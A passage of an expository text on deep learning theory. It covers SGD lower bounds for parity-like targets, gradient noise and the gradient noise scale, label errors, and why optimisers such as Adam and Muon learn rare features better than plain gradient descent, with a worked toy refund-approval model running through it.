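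They conjecture that SGD with one fresh example per update needs on the order of d^(L−1) updates to learn a target with leap L, or on the order of d when L = 1. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Order of updates | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | d | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |

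All three targets depend on the same four bits. In the first, z₁ correlates with the target, so the network learns it quickly. Once the network responds to z₁, the product z₁z₂ contains only one new bit, so z₂ is also easy to find, and the remaining bits follow in the same way. No single bit correlates with the last target, so the network has to find all four together.

Abbe and colleagues trained a network with d = 100 inputs on a sum of four products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the one before. The loss fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new product. Their proof is narrower than the conjecture. It covers two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and certain nested targets, trained one layer at a time with an extra step to keep the weights from growing too large. The theory also assumes that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as d grows.

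### Lower bounds for ordinary SGD

Many of these lower bounds rely on adversarial errors or on a modified form of SGD. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove lower bounds for standard SGD, where the only noise comes from drawing random examples. A multi-index model is a target function that depends on only a few directions of its d-dimensional input. To learn it, a network must turn its first-layer weights towards those directions.

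Random starting weights have an alignment of only about 1/√d with the right directions. At this alignment, the full gradient is tiny and noise dominates each update. The weights then drift much like a random walk, which does not favour the right directions, so the alignment stays small. Most of the difficulty is in proving this for real gradient noise, which depends on the data and changes as the weights move.

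One theorem by Barzilai and Shamir concerns the function sin(u·x), a close relative of parity for continuous inputs, where u is an unknown vector of length √d. If d is large enough, the loss of a two-layer network of moderate width very probably stays almost exactly at its starting value for at least e^(d^(1/3)) updates, even if the network's own units are sine functions. The theorem is mainly about how fast the difficulty grows with d. At d = 1,000 the bound is only about 22,000 updates, although they note that the proof works for any exponent below 1/2.

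A second result is that SGD needs roughly d^(k−1) updates when the information exponent k is 2 or more. The information exponent is the lowest degree at which a polynomial correlates with the target. Earlier work had found the same rate for modified versions of SGD.

These results assume Gaussian inputs, random starting weights, a small learning rate, and one example per update, although Barzilai and Shamir expect larger minibatches to need just as many examples in total. They also assume the correlation loss, which is minus the product of prediction and target. Gradients must be bounded, and rare extreme ones must not dominate. The proof establishes this last condition for two-layer networks but assumes it for deeper ones. The artificial network that learns parities appears to violate it. Training that reuses examples or transforms the labels can also beat the second bound.

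Barzilai and Shamir also show that the statistical-query model can overestimate how hard a problem is for SGD. When the target is one of the d input bits, a simple two-layer network trained with SGD can identify that bit in about log d updates, but a version of the query model predicts a complexity that grows as a power of d. A lower bound from that model therefore suggests that SGD may struggle, but doesn't prove that it will.

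### Supplying the intermediate steps

Some of these targets become easy to learn if the training data include intermediate answers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the slopes. With only this label, training worked for k = 1 and 2 but failed completely at k = 3, even after 20,000 updates. When they also trained the image-reading part of the network to predict each line's slope, 2,500 updates were enough for every k they tried. Each half of the task was easy, but with only the final label, the gradient contained almost no information about how to detect a line's slope.

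*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For a parity of 8 bits, the model first multiplies four pairs of bits, then multiplies the results in pairs, reaching the answer after seven products. If the loss covers every step and the model receives the correct earlier steps during training, one gradient update is enough. If the model has to build on its own earlier steps, the number of updates grows only logarithmically, provided extra data let it check those steps.

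There are 435 ways to choose 2 bits out of 30, compared with about 5.9 million ways to choose 8. By the same theorem, the variance of the gradient across targets can be as large as G²/435 for a pair, so a detectable signal is possible.

The transformer in the proof has a single layer, and much of it is fixed in advance. Its attention scores, which determine how much weight each earlier position gets, depend only on position, and a built-in function turns the average of two bits into their product. Training only has to find which positions to combine. The remedy also requires someone to supply the intermediate steps, and anyone who can write them out for a secret parity already knows the secret. The image experiment is closer to ordinary practice, since a person can label slopes without knowing how the final answer combines them. Intermediate labels also add to the constraint set, so if they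 were wrong, the model would be trained toward the wrong target, which is a specification failure rather than a learning failure.

### How far real tasks resemble parity

Parity is an extreme case because flipping any relevant bit flips the answer, and no smaller group of bits gives any information about it. Even a slight change to the input distribution can make smaller groups informative. Suppose the target is the product of three bits, and each bit is +1 with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5. Each relevant bit then has a covariance of 0.19 with the target, while irrelevant bits still have none, so a learner can find the relevant bits one at a time. Real inputs are rarely as balanced and independent as fair coin flips. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) likewise proves that, for some families of input distributions, a gradient-based method learns functions that shallow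 networks cannot express efficiently.

Most everyday rules also give partial credit. If the shop refused only requests that met five separate conditions, each condition would still make refusal more likely. The fraud flag is a single bit with a leap of 1, so its rarity is what slows training. Checksums and encryption are much closer to parity, because their designers wanted to remove partial credit. There is little evidence about tasks between these extremes. Barak and colleagues leave open how far tasks such as language processing and program writing contain parity-like subtasks.

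A mixture may be a better model of such tasks than a pure parity. One example is the target z₁ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ with d = 100. Learning z₁ takes roughly a hundred updates and halves the squared error. Learning the remaining product, which has a leap of 5, takes on the order of 100 million updates. For nearly all of that time, the loss curve would be flat, as if the model had learned all it could.

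## Noise in the gradient and what it does to the result

Targets like parity are hard because the useful part of the gradient is smaller than the random error in it. Every SGD update contains some of this error, called gradient noise, even on easy targets. The noise keeps the loss above its minimum, and in some networks it also affects which solution training reaches.

### How much a minibatch gradient varies

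Gradient noise averages to zero over all possible minibatches. Researchers describe its spread with a covariance matrix, Σ. If gᵢ is the gradient on one example and G is the gradient over all the data, then

Σ = average of (gᵢ − G)(gᵢ − G)ᵀ

The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of each parameter's gradient, and the other entries are the covariances between the gradients of two parameters. For a minibatch of B independent examples, the covariance of the minibatch gradient is Σ/B, so making the minibatch four times as large halves the typical error.

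In the two-parameter refund model, this error matters far more for b, the flag parameter, than for a, the general approval parameter. At the start of training, with 1 request in 100 flagged, the typical error in the gradient from a minibatch of 100 requests is 0.01 for a and 0.005 for b. The gradient for a is −0.49, which is 49 times its typical error, while the gradient for b is 0.005, no larger than its typical error.

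### Hovering above the minimum

Suppose the loss near its minimum is hx²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. Each gradient has an independent random error with variance σ². One update then gives

x ← (1 − ηh)·x − η·(error)

The first term shrinks the distance and the second adds new noise. The variance V of x settles where the two balance:

V = (1 − ηh)²·V + η²σ², so V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh))

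The average excess loss is hV/2, which equals

ησ² / (2(2 − ηh))

For h = σ² = 1, the excess loss is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.013 at 0.05. Halving the learning rate almost exactly halves the excess, but the parameter takes about twice as many updates to get near the minimum. Doubling the minibatch also halves the excess, because it halves σ², the variance of the minibatch gradient. The excess goes to infinity as ηh approaches 2, the same stability limit as in full-batch training.

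If ηh is small, the excess is about ησ²/4 whatever the curvature. A network has a great many directions, and their contributions add up.

Noise of this size could hide a rare flag's contribution on a loss curve, but it would not move the solution. In this simple bowl, x still averages zero, so lowering the learning rate at the end of training brings the parameter close to the right value. Noise can change where training ends up only if the loss has a more complicated shape or the noise varies with the parameter's value, and both are true in real networks.

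### Learning rate and minibatch size as a temperature

Theorists often replace SGD with a stochastic differential equation, which describes smooth motion with continuous random jolts:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) · Σ(θ)^½ dW

Here ∇L is the full gradient, dW stands for the jolts, and each update advances the time t by η. One unit of time therefore contains 1/η updates, each adding noise with covariance η²Σ/B, for a total of ηΣ/B. The strength of the noise depends only on the ratio η/B, so doubling both the learning rate and the minibatch size leaves it unchanged.

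Physicists use the same kind of equation to describe a particle moving through an energy landscape under random thermal forces, where η/B corresponds to the temperature. If the noise had the same variance s² in every direction and at every point, the parameters would eventually follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a setting is proportional to exp(−L/T), with T = ηs²/(2B).

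With η = 0.1, s² = 1 and B = 1, the temperature T is 0.05. Suppose the loss has two equally wide basins, and the one where the model follows the rare flag is lower by 0.001 nats. The run would spend only 2 per cent more time in the better basin than in the worse one. With B = 1,000, T falls to 0.00005 and the better basin becomes hundreds of millions of times more probable than the worse one. But in this model, the time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height divided by T. At this temperature, a run that started in the worse basin, behind a barrier of just 0.01 nats, would in practice never leave.

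Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, list conditions under which the temperature rule fails. The rule ignores momentum, a common addition to SGD that carries part of each update into the next. With a typical momentum of 0.9, the effective temperature is ten times what the rule predicts. The rule also breaks down for very large minibatches, where the size of the steps matters more than the noise. Full-batch gradient descent with a finite learning rate behaves roughly as if it were minimising L + (η/4)·‖∇L‖², which favours regions with small gradients.

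### The gradient noise scale

Developers choosing a minibatch size want to know when more examples per update stop being worth the computation. McCandlish and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2018, the gradient noise scale. Writing H for the Hessian, they approximated the expected fall in the loss from one update as

η‖G‖² − ½η² · (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. At the best learning rate for each minibatch size, this fall equals the fall from a noise-free update divided by 1 + B_noise/B, where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG). A minibatch of size B_noise thus makes half the progress of a noise-free update. One ten times larger makes 91 per cent, and one ten times smaller makes 9 per cent.

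The Hessian is expensive to compute, so in practice developers measure

B_simple = tr(Σ)/‖G‖²

which equals B_noise only if the curvature is the same in every direction. The measurement costs almost nothing in a large run. Each chip already computes a gradient on its own share of the minibatch, and comparing the lengths of these gradients with the length of their average gives both parts of the formula.

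For the refund model at the start of training, B_simple is about 0.05, so a single request is a large enough minibatch. Once the model approves every request with probability 0.99, the easy part of the gradient is gone and B_simple rises to about 200. Even at the start, the noise scale for the flag parameter alone is 99, or 9,999 if only 1 request in 10,000 is flagged. The initial overall figure is low because the gradient for general approval dominates it, so a developer who relied on it would choose a minibatch far too small to give a clear signal about the flag.

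In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured B_simple in 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators with 11 million to 1 billion parameters. B_simple depended heavily on the settings. In one language model, raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed it by nearly a factor of 10. But runs with well-matched learning rates followed almost the same curve, even when their minibatch sizes differed by a factor of 16. Models of different sizes also had similar noise scales at the same loss. These results support the idea of a training temperature, although the team trained each combination of settings with only one seed.

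These runs used AdamW, and doubling the learning rate while quadrupling the minibatch gave nearly identical curves. This departs from the simple η/B rule but agrees with theory, which predicts that for optimisers of this type the learning rate should grow with the square root of the minibatch size.

The noise scale was less reliable for its original purpose of predicting the critical batch size, beyond which larger minibatches bring diminishing returns. Aach and colleagues placed this point where doubling the minibatch required more than 20 per cent extra computation. The noise scale underestimated it for language models and image generators and overestimated it for image classifiers. Most of the overestimate disappeared when they used McCandlish and colleagues' looser threshold of 50 per cent.

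In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found a much bigger discrepancy. They took saved versions of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training each one with several minibatch sizes for 2 billion tokens. They counted a size as acceptable if the loss ended no more than 0.01 above the loss with smaller minibatches. The largest acceptable size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

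The disagreement may come partly from definitions. Aach and colleagues argue that this test measures the largest minibatch that training can tolerate, which is a more generous standard. The derivation also assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction, and neither assumption holds for language models. A minibatch size could also pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01 even if it stopped the model from learning the 1-in-10,000 flag.

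### Why gradient noise is not heat

Gradient noise depends on the parameters, unlike thermal noise, which pushes a particle equally in every direction and at every position. For example, a model with a single weight w might have to learn y = w*x, where w* is the correct weight and the inputs x come from a standard normal distribution. With squared error, the gradient on one example is (w − w*)x², which has a variance of 2(w − w*)². The noise shrinks as w approaches w* and is zero at w*, because the gradient is then zero on every example. The formula for how far above its minimum the loss settles does not apply in this case.

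Gradient noise is also anisotropic (stronger in some directions than in others). It tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss is steepest, although Huang and Deng warn that the usual formula for this alignment can be poor in practice. SGD therefore leaves steep, narrow basins more easily than wide ones of the same depth. In theoretical work that Huang and Deng review, the escape rate depends on the learning rate through a power law, not the exponential of the heat model. The parameters may also keep circulating after the loss has levelled off, which cannot happen in a system at thermal equilibrium.

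Researchers also disagree about how often very large errors occur. Several experiments have suggested that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than under a normal distribution. Some theorists model it with α-stable distributions, whose variance is infinite when the index α is below 2. Occasional large jumps could then carry the parameters out of a basin, and the escape time would depend mainly on the basin's width rather than its depth. The heavy tails would also persist in large minibatches. At α = 1.5, averaging 1,000 examples would reduce the noise only 10-fold, compared with 32-fold for noise with finite variance.

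According to Huang and Deng, other researchers have challenged the evidence for α-stable noise and proposed different causes for the extreme values. One is that the noise depends on the parameters' current values, since noise that scales with the parameters can produce extremes through repeated multiplication. For language models, another group attributes them to the text, in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

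The refund model shows how data alone can do this. Suppose the model approves everybody and 1 request in 10,000 is flagged. In 99 per cent of minibatches of 100, no request is flagged and the gradient for b is exactly zero. In nearly all the others it is 0.01, ten standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen under a normal distribution. The model learns about the flag only from these outliers. Many developers cap the length of each gradient to keep training stable, and a tight cap could weaken those updates in particular.

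### Noise equilibria

In many networks, the parameters can move in certain directions without changing the output. For example, in the model y = u·w·x, doubling u and halving w leaves the output unchanged. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient noise moves the parameters steadily along such directions towards a particular point.

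With squared error, the gradient is r·w for u and r·u for w, where r is the minibatch average of the prediction error times the input. After one update,

u² − w² ← (u² − w²)·(1 − η²r²)

With extremely small steps on the full data, u² − w² would keep its starting value. With noisy labels, r keeps varying even when u·w is right, so this difference shrinks at every update. If η = 0.1 and r² averages 1, the difference halves about every 69 updates. A run at u = 2 and w = 0.5 will drift towards u = w = 1. Both settings compute the same function, but the sharpness falls from 4.25 to 2.

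The general theorem covers a wide class of such symmetries, and for each one the resting point does not depend on where training started. In a matrix factorisation test, SGD ended where the theory predicted, while full-batch gradient descent from the same starting point ended an order of magnitude away. In a two-layer linear network, Ziyin and colleagues found that the noise led to sharper solutions for some data distributions and flatter ones for others.

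All the points along such a direction have the same loss, so this drift does not by itself cause a learning failure, but it can have side effects. If a layer's output stays the same when all its weights grow together, the noise makes those weights grow without limit unless weight decay counteracts the growth. If the noise moves a network into a sharper region, the network may also get closer to the stability limit.

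### Collapse towards simpler subnetworks

Noise can also remove parts of a network that would have lowered the loss. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from sets of parameters that SGD cannot leave. If all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, their gradients are also zero (for most common types of unit), so the unit stays switched off. If two units in the same layer have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. In both cases the network behaves like a smaller one.

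Near such a set, the noise is proportional to the distance from it. Suppose each update multiplies a small weight by either 1.21 or 0.81, with equal probability. On average, the weight grows by 1 per cent per update. But one rise and one fall together multiply it by 1.21 × 0.81 = 0.98, so after 100 updates the weight in a typical run has shrunk to 37 per cent of its original value. The average still grows because a few runs end with very large weights.

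Chen and colleagues turn this into an exact condition for a single parameter. Zero attracts the parameter if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero and D″(0) measures how fast the noise grows with distance. D is proportional to η/B. If L″(0) is negative, the loss falls as the parameter moves away from zero, and full-batch training with small steps would move it away. With enough noise, SGD takes it to zero anyway. SGD can therefore settle at a saddle point or even a local maximum of the loss.

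A unit that matters only for a rare requirement could be at particular risk of being lost to gradient noise, which would be a learning failure. The average gradient that increases its weights is weak, while ordinary examples that also activate it may add a lot of noise.

Chen and colleagues also found vanishing and duplicated units in trained deep networks. In a simplified linear model, they show that this collapse can improve performance on new data by removing units that would otherwise fit noise in the training data. They suggest this is why a long early phase with a high learning rate often helps. Whether collapse helps or harms a given network depends on what the lost units would have learned.

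### Single shuffling with batch normalisation

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by subtracting its average over the minibatch and dividing by its standard deviation. The output for one example therefore depends on the other examples in its minibatch. *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization* (Wu, Yun and Sra, 2023) compares two ways of forming minibatches. Single shuffling puts the data in a random order once and reuses that order in every epoch, while random reshuffling draws a new order for each epoch.

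Take four data points (x, y): (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 3) and (4, 0). The model normalises x and multiplies it by a slope. Over the full data, x and y are uncorrelated, so the best slope is 0. In a minibatch of two, normalisation turns the smaller x into −1 and the larger into +1, whatever their original values. The best slope then depends on the pairing:

| Minibatches, by x value | Best slope |
|---|---|
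| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | −1 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0.5 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 0.5 |

With single shuffling, a run uses one pairing throughout and converges to −1 or 0.5, depending on the seed. Neither value is correct, and a smaller learning rate doesn't help because the same error repeats in every epoch. Random reshuffling uses all three pairings about equally often, so the run ends near the average of their results, which is 0.

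Wu and colleagues call these wrong answers optima of a distorted loss. They prove that single shuffling converges to such an optimum in a linear network that normalises its inputs. Random reshuffling also has a distorted loss, but in their tests on synthetic data its optimum was much closer to that of the undistorted loss.

On CIFAR-10, deeper linear networks trained with single shuffling often diverged when evaluated on the full data. This happened across different learning rates, momentum values and minibatch sizes, but not with random reshuffling. For ResNet18, single shuffling only slowed the late stages of training. Most language models normalise each token separately, so they avoid this distortion. Reshuffling every epoch also prevents it and takes little extra computation.

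### Evidence that noise matters less

Noise does not always change what a network learns. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that only multiply matrices. The target is also a matrix, which combines separate input–output patterns, or modes, each with its own strength s. With two layers and small starting weights, noise-free training increases the network's strength w for each mode at a rate of 2(s − w)w. Starting from w = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.0 and a mode of strength 1 at time 3.5. The loss plateaus between learning the first mode and learning the second.

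With SGD, the network learned the modes in the same order but took longer. The noise along each mode peaked while the network was learning it; in theory, the peak for a two-layer network comes at the halfway point. The noise then faded to zero, leaving the mode at its correct strength. When the team added zero-mean random errors to the labels, the final strengths varied around values close to the correct ones, with a spread proportional to η/B.

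The exact equations depend on three assumptions: the inputs are idealised, the modes do not interact, and the layers stay balanced with one another. Corlouer and colleagues found the same general pattern when they relaxed the last two, but their networks had no ReLU units. The result does not hold even for all linear networks. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Pesme and colleagues in which noise steers a more restricted type of linear network towards solutions with fewer nonzero weights.

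In experiments on larger networks, Vyas and colleagues (2024) trained image networks and transformers on fresh data at every step. Runs that switched from high to low noise partway through reached the same solution as runs with low noise throughout. This suggests that noise may mainly delay progress when a model sees most examples only once.

In 2021, Geiping and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same images and matched SGD's performance without random minibatches, which were widely believed to be a main reason SGD's solutions work well on new data. They used the full data at every step and added a penalty on large minibatch gradients. The average squared length of a minibatch gradient is ‖G‖² + tr(Σ)/B, so this penalty favours regions where gradients vary less between examples. Their result suggests that the randomness itself is unnecessary, although its average effect may still matter.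 AISI still lists it as an open problem whether minibatch noise is essential or just a computational convenience.

### Random and systematic label errors

Wrong labels add to gradient noise, but they can also change which predictions are best. With squared error, the best prediction for an input is the average of its labels, so label errors that average zero at every input don't change it. With the refund model's loss, the best approval probability is the share of approvals among requests that look the same.

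Suppose 1 request in 100 is flagged, and the shop's staff accidentally record the opposite decision on a random 5 per cent of all requests. The best probabilities of approval become 0.95 for ordinary accounts and 0.05 for flagged ones. The model is less confident but makes the same decisions, even though 84 per cent of the recorded refusals are now mistakes.

These errors make the rule harder to learn because using the flag now lowers the loss by 0.026 nats instead of 0.056. The gradients also keep varying at the optimum, so SGD fluctuates around it at a higher loss instead of converging. With enough data and a falling learning rate, training can still recover the rule. Random reward errors cause similar problems in reinforcement learning.

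The effect of label errors also depends on whether they change during training. Huang and Deng distinguish labels that get new random errors at each update from labels with fixed errors. New errors keep the parameters moving even after the model fits the clean data perfectly, and in some models this motion leads to flatter or simpler solutions. If the errors are fixed, a large network may eventually memorise them, in which case it will repeat the staff's mistakes on those requests and possibly on similar ones.

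Systematic errors move the optimum itself. If staff approve 60 per cent of flagged requests, the best approval probability for a flagged account is 0.6, and a model that learns this probability will approve them all. Because the errors all go in the same direction, they do not cancel out. Like the favours for big spenders, this is a specification failure, which a larger minibatch or a lower learning rate cannot fix.

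## Uneven data and curvature: why some requirements are learned late or never

Even with correct labels and no gradient noise, training can leave a requirement unmet. The loss is usually much steeper in some directions than in others, and plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all of them.

### Steep and shallow directions

A bowl-shaped loss might have curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, with the parameters starting at a distance of 1 from the bottom in both. With a learning rate of 0.01, each update multiplies the distance in the steep direction by 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0 and the distance in the shallow direction by 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9999. The parameters reach the bottom of the steep direction in one update, but take about 46,000 updates to get within a hundredth of their starting distance in the shallow direction.

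A higher learning rate doesn't help much, because doubling it only halves the wait and the steep direction becomes unstable above 2/100 = 0.02. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. Its condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest, is 10,000. The number of updates plain gradient descent needs grows in proportion to the condition number.

The unfinished part is hard to see on a loss curve because the steep direction contributes 50 to the starting loss and the shallow one only 0.005. The first update removes 99.99 per cent of the loss.

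### Rare examples

Rare cases produce the same unevenness. Before training, when the refund model gives every request a probability of 0.5, the loss has a curvature of 0.25 in the direction of a, the general approval parameter. The curvature in the direction of b, the flag parameter, is 0.25 times the share of flagged requests, because b affects only those. If 1 request in 10,000 is flagged, the curvature is 10,000 times smaller for b than for a.

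If 1 request in 10,000 is flagged, a minibatch of 256 contains a flagged request only about once in 40 updates. Larger minibatches would include flags more regularly, but the average gradient for b would be just as small. Suppose the developer computes exact gradients over the whole distribution and uses a learning rate of 0.1. If 1 request in 100 is flagged, the model needs about 6,200 updates before it is more likely to refuse a flagged request than to approve it. If 1 in 10,000 is flagged, it needs about 1.1 million. Flags are 100 times rarer in the second case, but the wait grows by more than that because the model also becomes more confident about approving everybody, so b has to change more. A much higher learning rate would work for this tiny model, but in a large network a steeper direction would usually rule that out.

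A single rare exception adds little to the average loss, but language contains so many rare items that together they add a lot. Under Zipf's law, a common approximation, the frequency of the kth most common word is proportional to 1/k. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each word outside the top 1,000 then accounts for fewer than 1 in 11,000 words of text, but together these words make up about a third of the text.

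In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. They grouped the tokens the model had to predict by frequency, with each group covering about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, made progress on every group.

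To check that frequency was the cause, they created the same imbalance in images. They started with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of 10 classes, and added about 10,000 new classes of 5 images each by copying digits and stamping a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent almost completely failed to learn the new classes, which made up half the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. The team used all the data at every update, so the failure did not come from minibatches that lacked rare classes.

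Imbalance alone doesn't always cause the problem. Kunstner and colleagues also constructed imbalanced data on which gradient descent fitted every class quickly. They made the inputs so different from one another that the model could learn each example independently.

### What Adam changes

Adam gives each parameter its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the parameter's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and then applies

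θ ← θ − η · m/√v

If the gradient barely changes between updates, m/√v is close to +1 or −1, however small the gradient is. Adam then behaves like sign descent, which moves each parameter by η in the direction that lowers the loss.

On the refund data with 1 flag in 10,000, sign descent with exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1 raises *a* by 0.1 and lowers *b* by 0.1 at each update. After about 100 updates, the model approves ordinary requests with a probability above 0.9999 and flagged ones with a probability of 0.5. Then *a* almost stops changing while *b* keeps falling, so the model begins to refuse flagged requests. Plain gradient descent took 1.1 million updates to reach this point.

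Kunstner and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple model in which every class has its own input coordinate. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the loss on a class of frequency π falls in proportion to 1/(πt), where t is the training time. A class that makes up 1 example in 10,000 therefore takes 1,000 times as long to reach a given loss as one that makes up 1 in 10. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially and at the same rate for every class. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that this model favours sign descent, because the classes line up with individual parameters.

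Adam's advantage may also come from the network's design. Transformers combine very different groups of parameters, or blocks, such as the table that represents each token and the matrices that compute attention. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimated the range of curvatures in several networks. The overall range in transformers was similar to that in convolutional networks, an older design for images on which SGD does as well as Adam. But curvature differed much more from block to block in transformers. The average distance between the curvature distributions of two blocks was about 0.1 in the convolutional networks, 83 in GPT2 and 286 in an image transformer.

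SGD did worse than Adam wherever the blocks differed strongly, including in MLP-Mixer, a network without attention. Rescaling the layers of a small network also created the problem. In a pretrained GPT2, the distance was only 19, and SGD eventually reached a similar loss to Adam.

For quadratic losses, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) gives a mathematical reason: the time gradient descent needs grows with the condition number of the whole Hessian, while the time Adam needs can grow with the condition number of the worst-conditioned block. Suppose one block has curvatures of 100 and 50 and another has curvatures of 0.02 and 0.01. The condition number is 10,000 overall but only 2 within each block.

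Neither explanation covers every case. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) compared Adam and SGD on text, images, molecules and DNA, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both. On human DNA, which has only five tokens with nearly equal frequencies, SGD still ended about 11 per cent worse than Adam. On a large image collection, SGD ended about 12 per cent better than Adam in a transformer, despite the differences between the transformer's blocks. When the team repeated one of the imbalanced-image tests by Kunstner and colleagues with a more recent network design and a cap on gradient length, the gap between the optimisers shrank by about 93 per cent.

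The clearest pattern was that larger minibatches favoured Adam. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto had already found in *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) that well-tuned SGD with momentum can perform about as well as Adam on language modelling when minibatches are small.

The refund model suggests one reason. With minibatches of 256, the gradient for b is zero in 39 updates out of 40, so its average is a fortieth of its nonzero value, while its root mean square is about a sixth of that value. Adam scales its updates by the ratio of the two, so if its running averages cover many updates, it moves b by only about 16 per cent of the learning rate per update. With one request per minibatch, this drops to 1 per cent. SGD's average update to b does not depend on minibatch size, so Adam's advantage on the rare rule shrinks as minibatches get smaller.

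### Spectral optimisers

Adam rescales individual parameters, but a network may store a fact across a whole matrix of them. The matrix's gradient is a sum of patterns. Each pattern links a direction in the layer's input to a direction in its output, and has its own strength, called a singular value. Muon makes all the nonzero strengths approximately equal before it updates the matrix. Researchers call such methods spectral.

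Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested whether Muon helps a model learn rare facts. They invented biographies for more than 200,000 people and trained a language model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about them. A few people appeared often in the training data and most appeared rarely. With SGD, Adam and Muon, the model quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. On the rest, it did poorly with SGD, better with Adam, and much better still with Muon.

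Their theory explains the gap with a single matrix that stores facts. Suppose it stores 10,000 facts, and a fifth of them make up four-fifths of the data. Starting from zero, one step of gradient descent raises the score of each common fact's correct answer 16 times as much as that of each rare fact, relative to the wrong answers. To give the common facts a probability of 0.99, the step must raise their scores by about 13.8. The rare facts' scores then rise by only 0.86, which gives their correct answers a probability of about 0.0002, barely above the 0.0001 of random guessing. A Muon step that brings the common facts to 0.99 brings the rare ones to nearly the same probability.

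The proof assumes that the vectors representing different facts are at right angles to one another. Wang and colleagues found this to be roughly true in a Llama model. They prove that Adam can also learn the facts evenly, but only if the vectors line up suitably with the parameters. For other arrangements, it learns some facts much less well than others.

Uneven inputs can mislead gradient descent even when no example is rare. Braun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment*, study phase retrieval, where a network has to find a hidden direction w* from outputs of the form

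y = (w*·x)² + noise

The inputs x vary most along a different direction, which does not affect y. Their variance is 1 + λ along this distracting direction and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it.

Early in training, the network's outputs are too small, and increasing its weights in any direction helps correct this. Increasing them along the distracting direction helps fastest, because the inputs are largest there. In the equations for very small steps, the network's component along w* initially grows at a rate of 24, and the distracting component grows at 8(1 + λ). With λ = 10, the second rate is 88, so the distracting component grows nearly 13-fold in the time the component along w* takes to double. An idealised version of Muon increases the weights along both directions equally.

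Braun and colleagues prove that gradient descent eventually finds w* if its learning rate is small enough. In experiments with 300 input dimensions and 1,000 updates, gradient descent failed when the distraction was strong and the learning rate moderately large, while the spectral method succeeded. They then tried inputs whose variance followed a power law, with w* among the directions of least variance. Gradient descent stayed almost at right angles to w* throughout the run, while the spectral method gradually turned towards it. The loss was erratic for both methods, so a developer could not have used the loss curve to tell them apart.

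### Strong patterns first

Deep networks also add an order of learning of their own, even when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The linear networks that Corlouer and colleagues trained learned strong patterns before weak ones. A two-layer network with one weight per layer, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show why. Their product w = w₁w₂ should equal the pattern's strength s. If the loss is ½(s − w)², gradient descent with very small steps gives

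dw₁/dt = (s − w)·w₂ and dw₂/dt = (s − w)·w₁

By the product rule, dw/dt = (s − w)(w₁² + w₂²). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and each square is w, which gives the growth rate from the earlier discussion of noise:

dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

Saxe and colleagues solved this equation in 2013. Growth is slow while w is small, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weight. Starting from w₀, the network has half-learned the pattern at time

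t = ln(s/w₀ − 1)/(2s)

If w₀ is 0.001, the network takes 3.5 units of time to half-learn a pattern of strength 1, 23 for strength 0.1 and 110 for strength 0.01. With only one layer, the equation would be dw/dt = s − w, and the network would half-learn every pattern by time 0.7. The delay for weak patterns therefore comes from depth. If training stops early, the network will have learned the strongest patterns and almost nothing of the rest.

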